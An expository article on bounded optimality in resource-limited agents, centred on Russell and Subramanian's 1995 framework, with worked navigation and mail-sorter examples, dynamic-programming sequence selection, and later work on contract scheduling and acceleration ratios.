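# Optimising a program versus optimising its solution in resource-bounded agents

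## What it means to optimise a program rather than a solution

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot or a person. Theories of rational choice usually judge an agent by its actions. On the classical view, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Finding that action takes time and memory, and every real agent has limited amounts of both. Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality for such agents that applies to the program producing their actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine can run would do better, on average, over the tasks the agent may meet.

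A designer can optimise the solution by finding the best action for the task at hand, or optimise the program by finding the code whose actions, including their delays, have the highest expected utility over a task distribution. A task distribution is the set of possible tasks and the probability of each.

Optimising a program and optimising its solution to a particular request can lead to different choices, as an invented example shows. Suppose a navigation device scores up to 100 points for a route, minus one point for each second the driver waits. Nine requests in ten are easy and one in ten is hard. A quick program answers in one second, with a route worth 100 points on an easy request and 60 on a hard one. A thorough program takes 20 seconds and always finds a route worth 100. The quick program averages 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 95 points and the thorough one averages 100 − 20 = 80,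 so a designer who can install only one should install the quick one. Yet on a hard request the quick program scores 59 points, while the thorough one scores 80 even after the deduction for waiting.

### Agent function, program and architecture

The standard formal treatment is *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), in which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian distinguish three things that people usually treat as one when they talk about "the agent".

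The *agent function* maps everything the agent has perceived so far to the action it takes at that moment. The function must specify an action at every time step. While the agent is still thinking, it specifies a null action, which means the agent does nothing. The function therefore determines when the agent acts as well as what it does.

The *architecture* $M$ is the machine. At each time step it takes the program, the program's current internal state and the latest percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. The *agent program* $l$ is code from $\mathcal{L}_M$, the set of programs that $M$ can run. Running $l$ on $M$ realises exactly one agent function, $Agent(l, M)$. On a faster machine the same code would generally realise a different function, because its actions would come sooner.

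For a single task, optimising the solution means finding

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{a \in A} \; EU(a \mid o)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $o$ is everything the agent has perceived, $EU(a \mid o)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in the light of $o$, and "argmax" picks out the action that makes this quantity largest. An agent that met this standard at every moment of its life would have the agent function

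$$f_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{f} \; \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

$\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, $\mathit{effects}(f, E)$ is the sequence of states the world passes through when an agent with function $f$ acts in $E$, and $U$ is the utility of that sequence. Optimising the program means finding

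$$l_{opt} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \; \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\mathit{effects}(Agent(l, M), E))$$

Both formulas use the same scoring rule, but $f_{opt}$ is chosen from every mapping from percepts to actions, while $l_{opt}$ is chosen from the programs that a particular machine can run. Neither formula has a separate term for computing time, because delay already lowers the score through its effects. While a program computes, the machine issues null actions and the world keeps changing.

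Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for $M$ if some program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ realises it. Feasibility is much stricter than computability because the program must return the right output at the right moment, not just eventually. In any non-trivial environment, the perfectly rational function is usually infeasible because the next percept arrives before the machine has worked out the best response to the last one.

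They illustrate this with tournament chess. Each player has limited time on the clock, and a small flag drops when it runs out, which loses the game. It is possible to write a program that searches the game tree to its end and picks the best move in any position, but it might need $10^{50}$ times longer than it has. It would keep searching after its flag fell, since nothing in the code responds to that percept. The move it eventually chose would be right for the position, but the agent function it implements produces a long run of null actions and then a lost game, which is nothing like $f_{opt}$.

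A best program always exists. Suppose a chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is $2^{26}$ bits, or about 67 million, so the memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs do not play legal chess, but each has an expected score against a given population of opponents. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest score. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, presents this as the attraction of optimising the program, since it gives artificial intelligence a goal that is sure to have a solution.

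The argument proves only that a best program exists. It gives no method for finding that program, and the formula omits the computation needed to search for it. The search through $\mathcal{L}_M$ happens on another machine before the agent's life begins, so the agent spends time only on running $l_{opt}$. The program is also best only for a particular machine and task distribution. If the designer has the probabilities wrong, it may perform poorly on the tasks that actually arrive.

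### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a theory of artificial intelligence might require of an agent. The table gives the navigation device's scores, assuming it can hold only the quick program or the thorough one.

| Standard | What it optimises over | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Actions at every moment, as if computing took no time | 100 |
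| Calculative rationality | Actions as they stood when deliberation began, however late the answer | 80 |
| Metalevel rationality | Combinations of computations and action, separately for each decision | 97.1 |
| Bounded optimality | Programs the machine can run, over the task distribution | 95 |

Perfect rationality is the classical ideal of economics and philosophy. Its most general version in computer science is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more prior weight to those that a short program can describe. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy maximises expected reward but ignores the agent's own computation, even though an environment with a short description can take a lot of computation to predict.

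In practice, much of the theory in artificial intelligence delivered calculative rationality. Researchers proved that a planner or a decision procedure would eventually return the right answer, then looked for ways to speed it up. The exhaustive chess program and the thorough navigation program are both calculatively rational. An essay in the online magazine Edge illustrates the weakness of this standard with the decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but said they could not prove, that designs which meet the calculative standard are also poor starting points for building good bounded agents.

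The statistician I. J. Good described metalevel rationality, which he called "type II" rationality in 1971, as maximising expected utility while taking into account the utility lost to deliberation. For each decision, the agent should perform the computations that lead to the best result after that loss is subtracted. The navigation device would then run the quick program on easy requests, scoring 99 points, and the thorough program on hard ones, scoring 80, for an average of 97.1.

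No program on the device reaches that figure, because it would have to tell easy requests from hard ones, which takes time. If a test for this takes $t$ seconds and runs before every request, the average becomes 97.1 − $t$. A program with a one-second test still beats the quick program by 1.1 points, but if the test takes three seconds, the device does better to skip it and answer every request quickly. Russell and Subramanian raise this objection to the metalevel standard. Reasoning about which computations to perform, or metareasoning, is itself computation, and choosing the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem. Good himself proposed a workable metalevel procedure for chess that was far from optimal.

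Bounded optimality avoids the difficulty by treating metareasoning as more code in the program. A bounded-optimal program includes only as much metareasoning as is worth its running time on average, which may be none. Russell and Subramanian add that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide when a designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. They differ once one program has to handle many decisions or situations.

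Russell later drew a stronger conclusion, that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. He argues that there is no answer to what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do, and that one can only ask which configuration would do best on average. This seems right for instructing the agent but too strong for evaluating it. A hard request still has a best route, and an observer with more time could find it and use it to grade the device. Telling the device to take the best route does not help if it cannot find that route in time.

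### Limits as constraints and limits as prices

A limit on computing can enter the problem in two ways. A "panoramic" account restricts the candidates to a limited class and looks for the best member. A "cost-theoretic" account subtracts a penalty for resource use from utility. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) take these terms from the philosopher Thomas Icard in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, a mathematical study of what it is to behave as if pursuing a goal.

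The choice between a time limit and a time penalty affects which program wins. If the navigation device loses no points for waiting up to a fixed cut-off, the thorough program wins by 100 points to 96 when the cut-off is 20 seconds or more. With a cut-off of 19 seconds, it returns no route and the quick program wins. If the device instead has no cut-off but loses $c$ points per second, the thorough program scores 100 − 20$c$ and the quick one 96 − $c$, so the thorough program wins as long as $c$ is less than about 0.21. An agent may as well use all the time allowed under a cut-off, but under a penalty each further second has to improve the solution by more than the points it loses.

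Russell and Subramanian's framework represents resource limits as constraints on programs and the value of time as part of the utility function. The machine's speed and memory are constraints because they determine which programs belong to $\mathcal{L}_M$ and how far a program gets in one time step. With a fixed deadline, an action has the same value at any moment before the deadline and no effect after it. With a fixed time cost, taking the same action at time $t_2$ instead of $t_1$ lowers utility by $c(t_2 - t_1)$, as when someone keeps a taxi waiting. They concede that a fixed time cost can only be an approximation, since utility has a finite range and cannot keep falling forever.

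Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, considers a case in which the penalty for computing changes. It splits the value of running a computation into two components. Object-related value comes from knowing more about the problem, such as which disease a patient has. Inference-related value is the penalty for the computing itself, especially the delay. The agent should maximise the net result, which Horvitz calls comprehensive value.

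His example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit deciding whether to give a costly treatment. The decision depends on the probability that the patient has a certain respiratory condition. The system can estimate this by averaging random samples from a simulation, and the estimate grows more precise the longer the simulation runs. Or it can use a simplified model that leaves out the less important dependencies among symptoms and diseases. This method gains precision faster at first but more slowly later. A physician has specified in advance how quickly an answer loses value with delay, using a factor that multiplies the answer's value and falls from one towards zero as time passes.

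When the factor falls slowly, simulation reaches the higher peak of comprehensive value, and the system should stop it at that peak even though more time would still sharpen the estimate. If the patient then shows signs of poor oxygenation, the factor falls steeply and the simplified model reaches the higher peak. Each second of delay now loses more value, although the machine and the medical question are the same. Horvitz argued from sketched curves and reported no measurements in this example, so it shows that the ranking of two methods can reverse, but not how often it does so in real wards.

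In dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning in stages, Bellman's principle holds that a plan that is optimal now will still be optimal at the next step, given the situation at that point. McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that can adopt any policy, but they also show, with a counterexample involving limited memory, that it can fail when the policy must come from a restricted class. The best program that fits in a small memory may therefore reach a point from which another permitted program would do better. It is still the best choice overall, because the designer had to choose one program for the whole run.

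### Origins of the distinction

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) included computational limits in the definition of rational choice. Simon proposed treating an organism's limited ability to calculate as an internal constraint on what it can choose to do, like its top speed of movement.

Two decades later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two senses of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the conditions the agent faces, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. He illustrated the distinction with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Once the prices and requirements are fixed, that diet is the one substantively rational answer. The procedural question is how to find it and how much computing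 that takes. Good methods exist for the diet problem. In the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, listing every tour would reveal the best one, but with enough cities there are too many tours for any computer to list. A theory that only prescribes the shortest tour is then useless as advice, and Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions.

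Simon's agents satisfice, which means they search until they find an option that meets a preset level of aspiration. He granted that one could weigh the resources that computation uses against the expected return and calculate the ideal moment to stop, but he thought that calling this optimisation hid the real change, from characterising the best answer to devising a workable method. He did not go on to ask which procedure was best, and Russell and Subramanian regard this as the gap in his research programme. For certain problems, researchers could calculate the best level of aspiration, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed, and no general account emerged of how to build a bounded agent.

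The term "bounded rationality" goes back to Simon's work and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, now covers both descriptions of how people choose and standards for how limited agents should choose. In *Bounded Rationality*, on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, Habryka and Demski use the term only in the second sense and insist that it names a type of rationality, not a type of irrationality. Simon's work also influences current software engineering. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes calling a software agent's behaviour correct if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had. This test still applies to single decisions. It might count the navigation device's 60-point route as a fault, since another 19 seconds of computation would have been worthwhile for that request. Under bounded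 optimality, the same route is acceptable because it comes from the program with the best average.

By Russell and Subramanian's account, an informal idea of bounded optimality seems to have become common among artificial intelligence researchers in the mid-1980s. In 1987, Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for a system that picks, from its available inference strategies, the one with the greatest comprehensive value for a given problem. This is closer to metalevel rationality than to the later meaning, because the system chooses afresh for each problem. Russell and Subramanian also quote a broader phrasing of his that refers to "assumptions about expected problems", which suggests a task distribution. Their own paper tied the term to programs. They compare this change to the move in moral philosophy from act utilitarianism, which assesses individual acts by their consequences, to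 rule utilitarianism, which assesses general policies. Philosophers made that move because of conflicts between individual and social rationality, not because the right act was difficult to compute.

Russell and Subramanian made three claims about bounded optimality: that it is desirable in a real system, that one can build programs that provably have it, and that artificial intelligence as a whole is usefully described as the study of it. They expected little dispute about the first claim and left the third to be judged over time. The second required proofs, and because they could not identify the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer, they began with a far simpler case, a machine that sorts mail.

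## A mail sorter with a provably best program

An automated mail sorter scans the address on each letter and sends it to a bin. Letters arrive one at a time, at irregular intervals, and the machine jams if it hasn't chosen a bin for one letter before the next arrives. Russell and Subramanian used a simplified model of such a machine to show that a designer can find a program and prove that it is bounded-optimal.

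The sorter in the model has a library of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure recommends a bin, and the designer knows its runtime $t$ and its quality $q$, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. If a correct sort earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, $q$ is the probability that the procedure picks the right bin.

A program is a fixed list of these procedures. The machine runs them in order on the same scanned image and stores the recommendation of the best procedure it has completed. When time runs out or the list ends, it carries out that recommendation and starts again with the next letter. Each letter is a fresh random draw and the scores are added together, so the program with the highest expected score on a single letter also has the highest expected score over the whole run.

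### Known deadlines and known costs

If every letter has the same fixed deadline, the best program is a single procedure, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. Adding a weaker procedure would only use up time, because the machine would not use its recommendation. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the score by $c$ points, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the largest $q - ct$.

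Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with a library of three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and runtimes of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a fixed deadline of 6 seconds, the 5-second procedure is the best program. With a time cost of $c$ points per second instead, each procedure's net score is $(0.1 - c)$ times its runtime, because its quality is 0.1 points per second of runtime. The 7-second procedure is therefore best at any time cost below 0.1 points per second, and above that all three score less than zero.

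### An uncertain deadline

The real deadline for a letter is the arrival of the next one, and the designer knows only how likely that is at each moment. In the model, a signal announces the deadline, and an agent that responds at once still meets it. The sorter can therefore keep computing until the signal and then act on the best recommendation it has. Russell and Subramanian leave aside the case without a signal, in which an agent that keeps deliberating may miss the deadline. Their example is a researcher who keeps improving a paper and risks someone else publishing first.

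The value of a program is now an average over possible deadlines:

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\right] Q_i$$

Here $s$ is a list of $m$ procedures, $T_i$ is the time at which the $i$-th procedure finishes, and $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline arrives by time $t$. $Q_i$ is the quality of the best procedure among the first $i$. Each term multiplies $Q_i$ by the probability that the deadline arrives while $Q_i$ is the best quality available. For the last procedure, $P_d(T_{m+1})$ is set to 1, since no later procedure can replace its answer.

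In the worked example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The table gives the value of every sensible program, along with its value if the 2-second procedure had a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2. Russell and Subramanian calculate the value of 0.25 for running all three procedures in order. The other values, including the whole right-hand column, follow from their formula by arithmetic.

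| Program | Value | Value with 0.3 for the 2-second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 5-second, then 7-second | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
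| All three in order | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.30 |

The 7-second procedure gives the best answers, but it finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so on its own it scores lower than the 5-second procedure. Russell and Subramanian call the 2-second procedure followed by the 5-second one a bounded-optimal sequence. This is correct, but the sequence only ties with the 5-second procedure alone, so their example is not a case where a sequence does better than any one procedure. It becomes one if the quality of the 2-second procedure is raised to 0.3, because the sequence then scores 0.30 and no single procedure scores more than 0.25.

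An observer who knew each letter's deadline in advance could pick the best procedure for that letter. With the original qualities, those choices would score 0 on letters that allow less than 2 seconds, 0.2 on those that allow 2 to 5 seconds, 0.5 on those that allow 5 to 7 seconds and 0.7 on the rest, for an average of 0.37. The best program averages 0.25. On a letter that allows 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure would have been better, but the sorter cannot tell that letter from one that allows 4 seconds.

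The advantage of a sequence depends on the signal. Without the signal, the sorter would have to act at a time fixed in advance. If it ran the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it would act after 7 seconds, in time for 30% of letters, and the program's value would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Improving the 2-second procedure would not raise this value, because the sorter would never use that procedure's recommendation. The best program would then be a single procedure, here the 5-second one.

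### Performance profiles and anytime algorithms

A performance profile gives the quality of a program's answer as a function of when the program is interrupted. For the sorter it is a staircase that rises each time a better procedure finishes. When all deadlines in a range are equally likely, a program's value is proportional to the area under its profile. The two programs in the example tie because their areas are equal. The 5-second procedure alone has a quality of 0.5 from 5 to 10 seconds, for an area of 2.5. The two-procedure sequence has a quality of 0.2 from 2 to 7 seconds and 0.5 from 7 to 10 seconds, for an area of 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5. Running the 2-second procedure first provides an early answer but delays the better one by 2 seconds, and here the gain equals the loss.

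Performance profiles and the signal, called the herald, come from research on robot planning. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects on at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly.

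Dean and Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for the kind of program that suits this robot. It can be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead, it returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve in a regular way with time. They contrast it with a procedure that gives nothing useful until a fixed moment and does not improve afterwards. Such a procedure works well when the time available hardly varies, since an engineer can tune it to the average. When the time varies a lot and the robot has other objects to attend to, they argue that gradual improvement does better over a wide range of natural problems.

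Each of the sorter's procedures gives no result until it finishes. But when the designer arranges them in a list in order of quality, the list can cope with interruption, behaving like a rather coarse anytime algorithm.

### Finding the best sequence

Most of the possible lists of $n$ procedures are easy to rule out. If a better procedure comes immediately before a worse one, the machine never uses the worse one's recommendation, so removing it loses nothing and lets later procedures finish sooner. If a procedure comes immediately before one that is both faster and better, it can be removed too. The designer therefore needs to consider only lists that run from quick and crude to slow and accurate. This leaves at most $2^n$ candidates, one for each subset of the library. Adding a better procedure to the end of a list never lowers the list's value, because the machine keeps its earlier answer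 until the new one is ready.

Russell and Subramanian find the best of these lists by dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. They number the procedures in order of quality and fill in a table $S(i,t)$, the highest value of any list that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$. Each entry comes from the rule

$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i} \left[\, S(k, t-t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1 - P_d(t)) \,\right]$$

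Here $t_i$ is the runtime of procedure $i$, and $k$ is the procedure before it, or 0 if there is none. Adding procedure $i$ raises the quality of the answer from $q_k$ to $q_i$, but only if the deadline comes after $t$. The rule multiplies this improvement by the probability that it arrives in time, then adds the result to the value of the best list ending with $k$.

In the worked example, the 2-second procedure contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Following it with the 5-second procedure, which then finishes at 7 seconds, adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09 and brings the total to 0.25. The 7-second procedure would finish at 14 seconds, after the last possible deadline, so it adds nothing.

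The calculation takes time $O(n^2L)$, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a constant times $n^2L$, where $L$ is the sum of all the runtimes. For a library of 40 networks with runtimes of 1 to 40 seconds, $L$ is 820 and $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million, while there are about 1.1 trillion subsets. The designer does this calculation before the sorter handles any letters.

The factor $L$ can still be large, since measuring the same runtimes in milliseconds instead of seconds makes the table a thousand times longer. Russell and Subramanian note that rounding the runtimes gives an efficient approximation, and they found exact methods without the factor $L$ for some common deadline distributions. If the deadline is equally likely at any moment in an interval longer than the total of all the runtimes, the method takes $O(n^2)$ steps. If the interval is shorter, as in the worked example,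 it takes $O(n^3)$. It also takes $O(n^2)$ steps for an exponential distribution, under which the chance of an interruption in the next second does not depend on how long the machine has already waited.

For arbitrary distributions there may be no fast exact method. Russell and Subramanian report a 1994 result by John Binder that any algorithm that can learn about the distribution only by querying $P_d(t)$ at one time after another needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. A simple example gives some intuition, though it is not Binder's proof. If the runtimes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every subset of $n$ procedures finishes at a different time, so there are $2^n - 1$ times at which the probability might matter. The result does not rule out a fast method that uses a formula for the distribution, and Russell and Subramanian had no proof that the general problem is hard. It does mean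 that even in this small class, a best program can be simple to run but take a long time to find.

### The simulated sorter

Russell and Subramanian also tested the method in a simulation. They assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds reads an address correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, and created 40 networks with runtimes from 1 to 40 seconds in one-second steps. Under this formula, the 1-second network is right 59% of the time, the 2-second network 83% and the 5-second network 99%. The sorter could also reject a letter immediately. The score combined sorting accuracy, the share of letters rejected and how fast letters arrived.

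They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule chose the network with a 50% chance of finishing before the next letter arrived, and the other chose the network with a 90% chance. All the single networks had immediate rejection as a fallback. A single network was a realistic alternative, because a real mail-reading system that Bernhard Boser and colleagues described in 1992 used one on a chip.

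The best sequence and the best single network both earned the most per second when about 6 letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% more. When letters arrived more slowly, its advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, since a short network at the start of the sequence gave the sorter a result to act on if the next letter came early. When letters came every 1 to 4 seconds, several short networks did better than one longer network. The 50% rule did about as well as the best single network when letters came 2 seconds apart or less, but much worse when they were more than 5 seconds apart. The 90% rule did poorly at intervals of 3 seconds or less and caught up at longer ones.

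In another test, Russell and Subramanian kept the average time between arrivals at 20 seconds and varied how irregular the arrivals were. The sequence scored nearly the same throughout, and its lead over the best single network grew as arrivals became less regular. They concluded that a limited agent should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated. The result supports this for agents that face unpredictable interruptions and can always fall back on an earlier answer.

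The 7% gain needs no extra hardware, but it is hard to say how much of it would remain in a real sorting office. The accuracy curve is a convenient formula, not a measurement of real networks. It also flattens quickly, so every network that runs for 6 seconds or more is over 99% accurate, and the library of 40 contains only a few really different options. Russell and Subramanian do not give the weights in the score or the value of a rejected letter, and changing either could change the percentage. It is more certain that the best list has some advantage, because a single network is a list of length one and the best list cannot do worse.

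### Learning the procedures

The proofs so far assume that the designer already has good procedures and knows their exact qualities. Russell and Subramanian relax this assumption by letting a learning algorithm produce one procedure for each possible runtime and estimate its quality from training letters. They use agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about what the correct rule looks like and only requires the algorithm to come close to the best rule in a given finite class.

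Suppose each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with its runtime, except with probability $\delta$. Suppose also that each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, except with probability $\delta_q$. Their Theorem 7 states that the program $l$ built from these procedures satisfies

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l_{opt}, M, \mathbf{E}) - \epsilon - 2\epsilon_q$$

Here $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected score of $l$ on machine $M$ over the environments $\mathbf{E}$. If the best sequence contains $m$ procedures, this bound holds with probability above $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$. The $\epsilon$ appears because the value of a sequence is a weighted average of the qualities of its procedures, so replacing each with one that is at most $\epsilon$ worse lowers the value by at most $\epsilon$. The $2\epsilon_q$ appears because the designer may overrate the chosen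 sequence by $\epsilon_q$ and underrate a better one by the same amount. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the learned program's expected score is at most 0.04 below that of the best program. If the best sequence has five procedures and both failure probabilities are 0.001, the bound holds with probability above 99%.

The stated probability seems slightly too high. The algorithm may choose any of the learned procedures, so the proof needs accurate quality estimates for all of them, not just the $m$ in the best sequence. Multiplying $\delta_q$ by the total number of learned procedures would fix this without changing the size of the error. The theorem also assumes runtimes and deadline probabilities are known, and it does not count training, which happens before the agent starts work. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns while it works may have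 no stable best configuration. If its memory is too small, it may have to keep rewriting itself as its current program becomes obsolete.

### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when they compare algorithms. They usually ignore constant factors and look at how quickly the running time grows with the size of the problem. Russell and Subramanian propose a corresponding standard for agents, called asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program $l$ meets this standard if there is a constant $k$ such that, for every program $l'$,

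$$V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $kM$ is the same machine with $k$ times the speed or $k$ times the memory. A program that meets the standard can match any program on the original machine if it runs on a machine that is better by a fixed factor. The worst-case form compares the lowest scores in environments of a given complexity and requires the inequality only when the complexity is large enough. Russell and Subramanian prove that the usual notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of the worst-case form, in which only correct answers score and faster ones score higher.

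They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because an agent program controls how long it runs. Letting it run $k$ times longer would mean changing the program or slowing down its environment.

In the worked example, the 7-second procedure alone scores 0.21, below the best score of 0.25. On a machine $k$ times faster it finishes after $7/k$ seconds and scores $0.7 - 0.49/k$, which reaches 0.25 once $k$ is about 1.09. It is therefore asymptotically bounded-optimal, since a machine about 9% faster is enough to make up the difference. The 2-second procedure is not, because its score stays below 0.2 however fast the machine is. Asymptotic bounded optimality distinguishes programs that need better hardware from programs that need a better design, but it is only informative if $k$ is fairly small. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge this by making an exception for enormous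 values of $k$.

A program can meet this standard without being designed for a particular deadline. Russell and Subramanian call a program universal if it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every value function in a family of functions that rank actions the same way and differ only in how time affects the actions' value. They build one by running, in order, the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the original three procedures, there is nothing to run for the 1-second deadline. The 2-second procedure is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, so it runs twice, and the 7-second procedure is best for 8 seconds.

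On a machine four times faster, the universal program produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine produces an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. The universal program's answer is therefore at least as good at every moment, whatever the distribution of deadlines. In the simulated sorter, the universal program on the faster machine also had higher throughput and accuracy than programs designed for each pattern of arrivals and run on the original machine.

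Those comparisons give the universal program better hardware, so they do not show that it is a good choice for a designer who knows the deadlines. Calculations from the worked example show how much it loses by not being designed for a particular deadline. On the original machine, the universal program's 7-second procedure finishes too late, after 11 seconds, so the program scores 0.16, while the best program scores 0.25. On the faster machine, the universal program scores about 0.55, and the best program for that machine scores about 0.58.

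The universal program also has to stop at the right time. With uncertain deadlines, it acts when the signal arrives. With a known time cost, the designer has to set the quality level at which it stops, much like the aspiration level in Simon's account of satisficing. The designer works out this level from the best program for that cost, which again requires some knowledge of the task.

Russell and Subramanian hoped that universal programs would serve as parts of larger systems. A sorter might use one program to locate the address and another to read it, and would have to divide its time between them. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1993 result by Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell that the best division can be found in time proportional to the size of the system, if the parts form a tree with a limited number of branches at each point. Zilberstein later surveyed problems of dividing and controlling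 computing time in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996).

### Later work on unknown deadlines

Since then, researchers have developed the doubling construction into a field called contract scheduling. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return a useless answer if stopped early. Contract scheduling studies how to run such an algorithm repeatedly, for increasingly long periods, so that a good answer is available whenever an interruption comes. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, by Zilberstein and colleagues, shows how to order the runs optimally, both with and without probabilities for the deadline.

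Researchers usually judge a schedule by its acceleration ratio. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) describes the ratio as the increase in processor speed needed to make up for not knowing when the interruption will come. Formally, it is the largest possible value of $T/\ell$, where $T$ is the time of the interruption and $\ell$ is the length of the longest run completed by then.

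For runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, the ratio is 4. Suppose an interruption comes just before the 16-second run finishes. Almost 31 seconds have passed, and the longest completed run is 8 seconds, so the ratio is just under 4. About half the time went to the unfinished run and about a quarter to runs shorter than 8 seconds. No schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4, and according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve 4 under very mild assumptions. Russell and Subramanian's universal program uses the same construction and has the same factor of four.

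Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) extended the problem from one processor to several in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* gives the best possible ratio for any number of problems on any number of identical processors.

The acceleration ratio considers only the worst possible interruption, whereas bounded optimality averages over a distribution. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. Its goal is a schedule whose ratio never exceeds 4, even if the designer's information about the deadline is wrong, and which does as well as possible if that information is right. Earlier work had shown that the best possible ratio with one correct prediction of the interruption is 2. The designer scales the doubling schedule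 so that a run ends at the predicted moment, and that run takes up half the total time.

Such a schedule depends heavily on the prediction. Suppose it includes an 8-second run that ends at exactly 16 seconds, the predicted time. If the interruption comes a hundredth of a second early, the longest completed run is 4 seconds and the ratio is almost 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule with both guarantees has this weakness.

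They show how to keep the average loss to about 2.77, or $4 \ln 2$, when the designer has a probability distribution instead of a single prediction. The loss is the average interruption time divided by the average length of the longest completed run. For some distributions, no schedule that also keeps the worst-case guarantee of 4 can do better. They also show that, for the distribution with the greatest loss, performance declines gradually as the prediction becomes less accurate. A designer who is unsure of the task distribution can therefore use an estimate of it and still limit the loss if the estimate is wrong.

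These ratios measure lost time, and how much quality is lost as a result depends on the performance profile. On the simulated sorter's accuracy curve, a 5-second run is 98.9% accurate, so getting only a quarter of 20 seconds loses little accuracy. Getting only a quarter of 4 seconds lowers accuracy from about 97% to 59%. Russell and Subramanian's method accounts for such differences, but unlike contract scheduling, it requires the qualities and deadline probabilities.

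### How far the proof reaches

The sorter's program is the best in a very small class. A list of procedures cannot choose which network to run based on the letter, combine the recommendations of two networks, or use the partial results of one to speed up another. A slightly richer class can contain a better program. In the example where the 2-second procedure has a quality of 0.3, suppose that it also reliably indicates which letters it has read correctly, and that the 5-second procedure is right on half of the others. A program that kept the first procedure's recommendation for the letters indicated as correct would be right on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of letters after 7 seconds, instead of 50%. Its value would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.345, compared with 0.30 for the provably best list.

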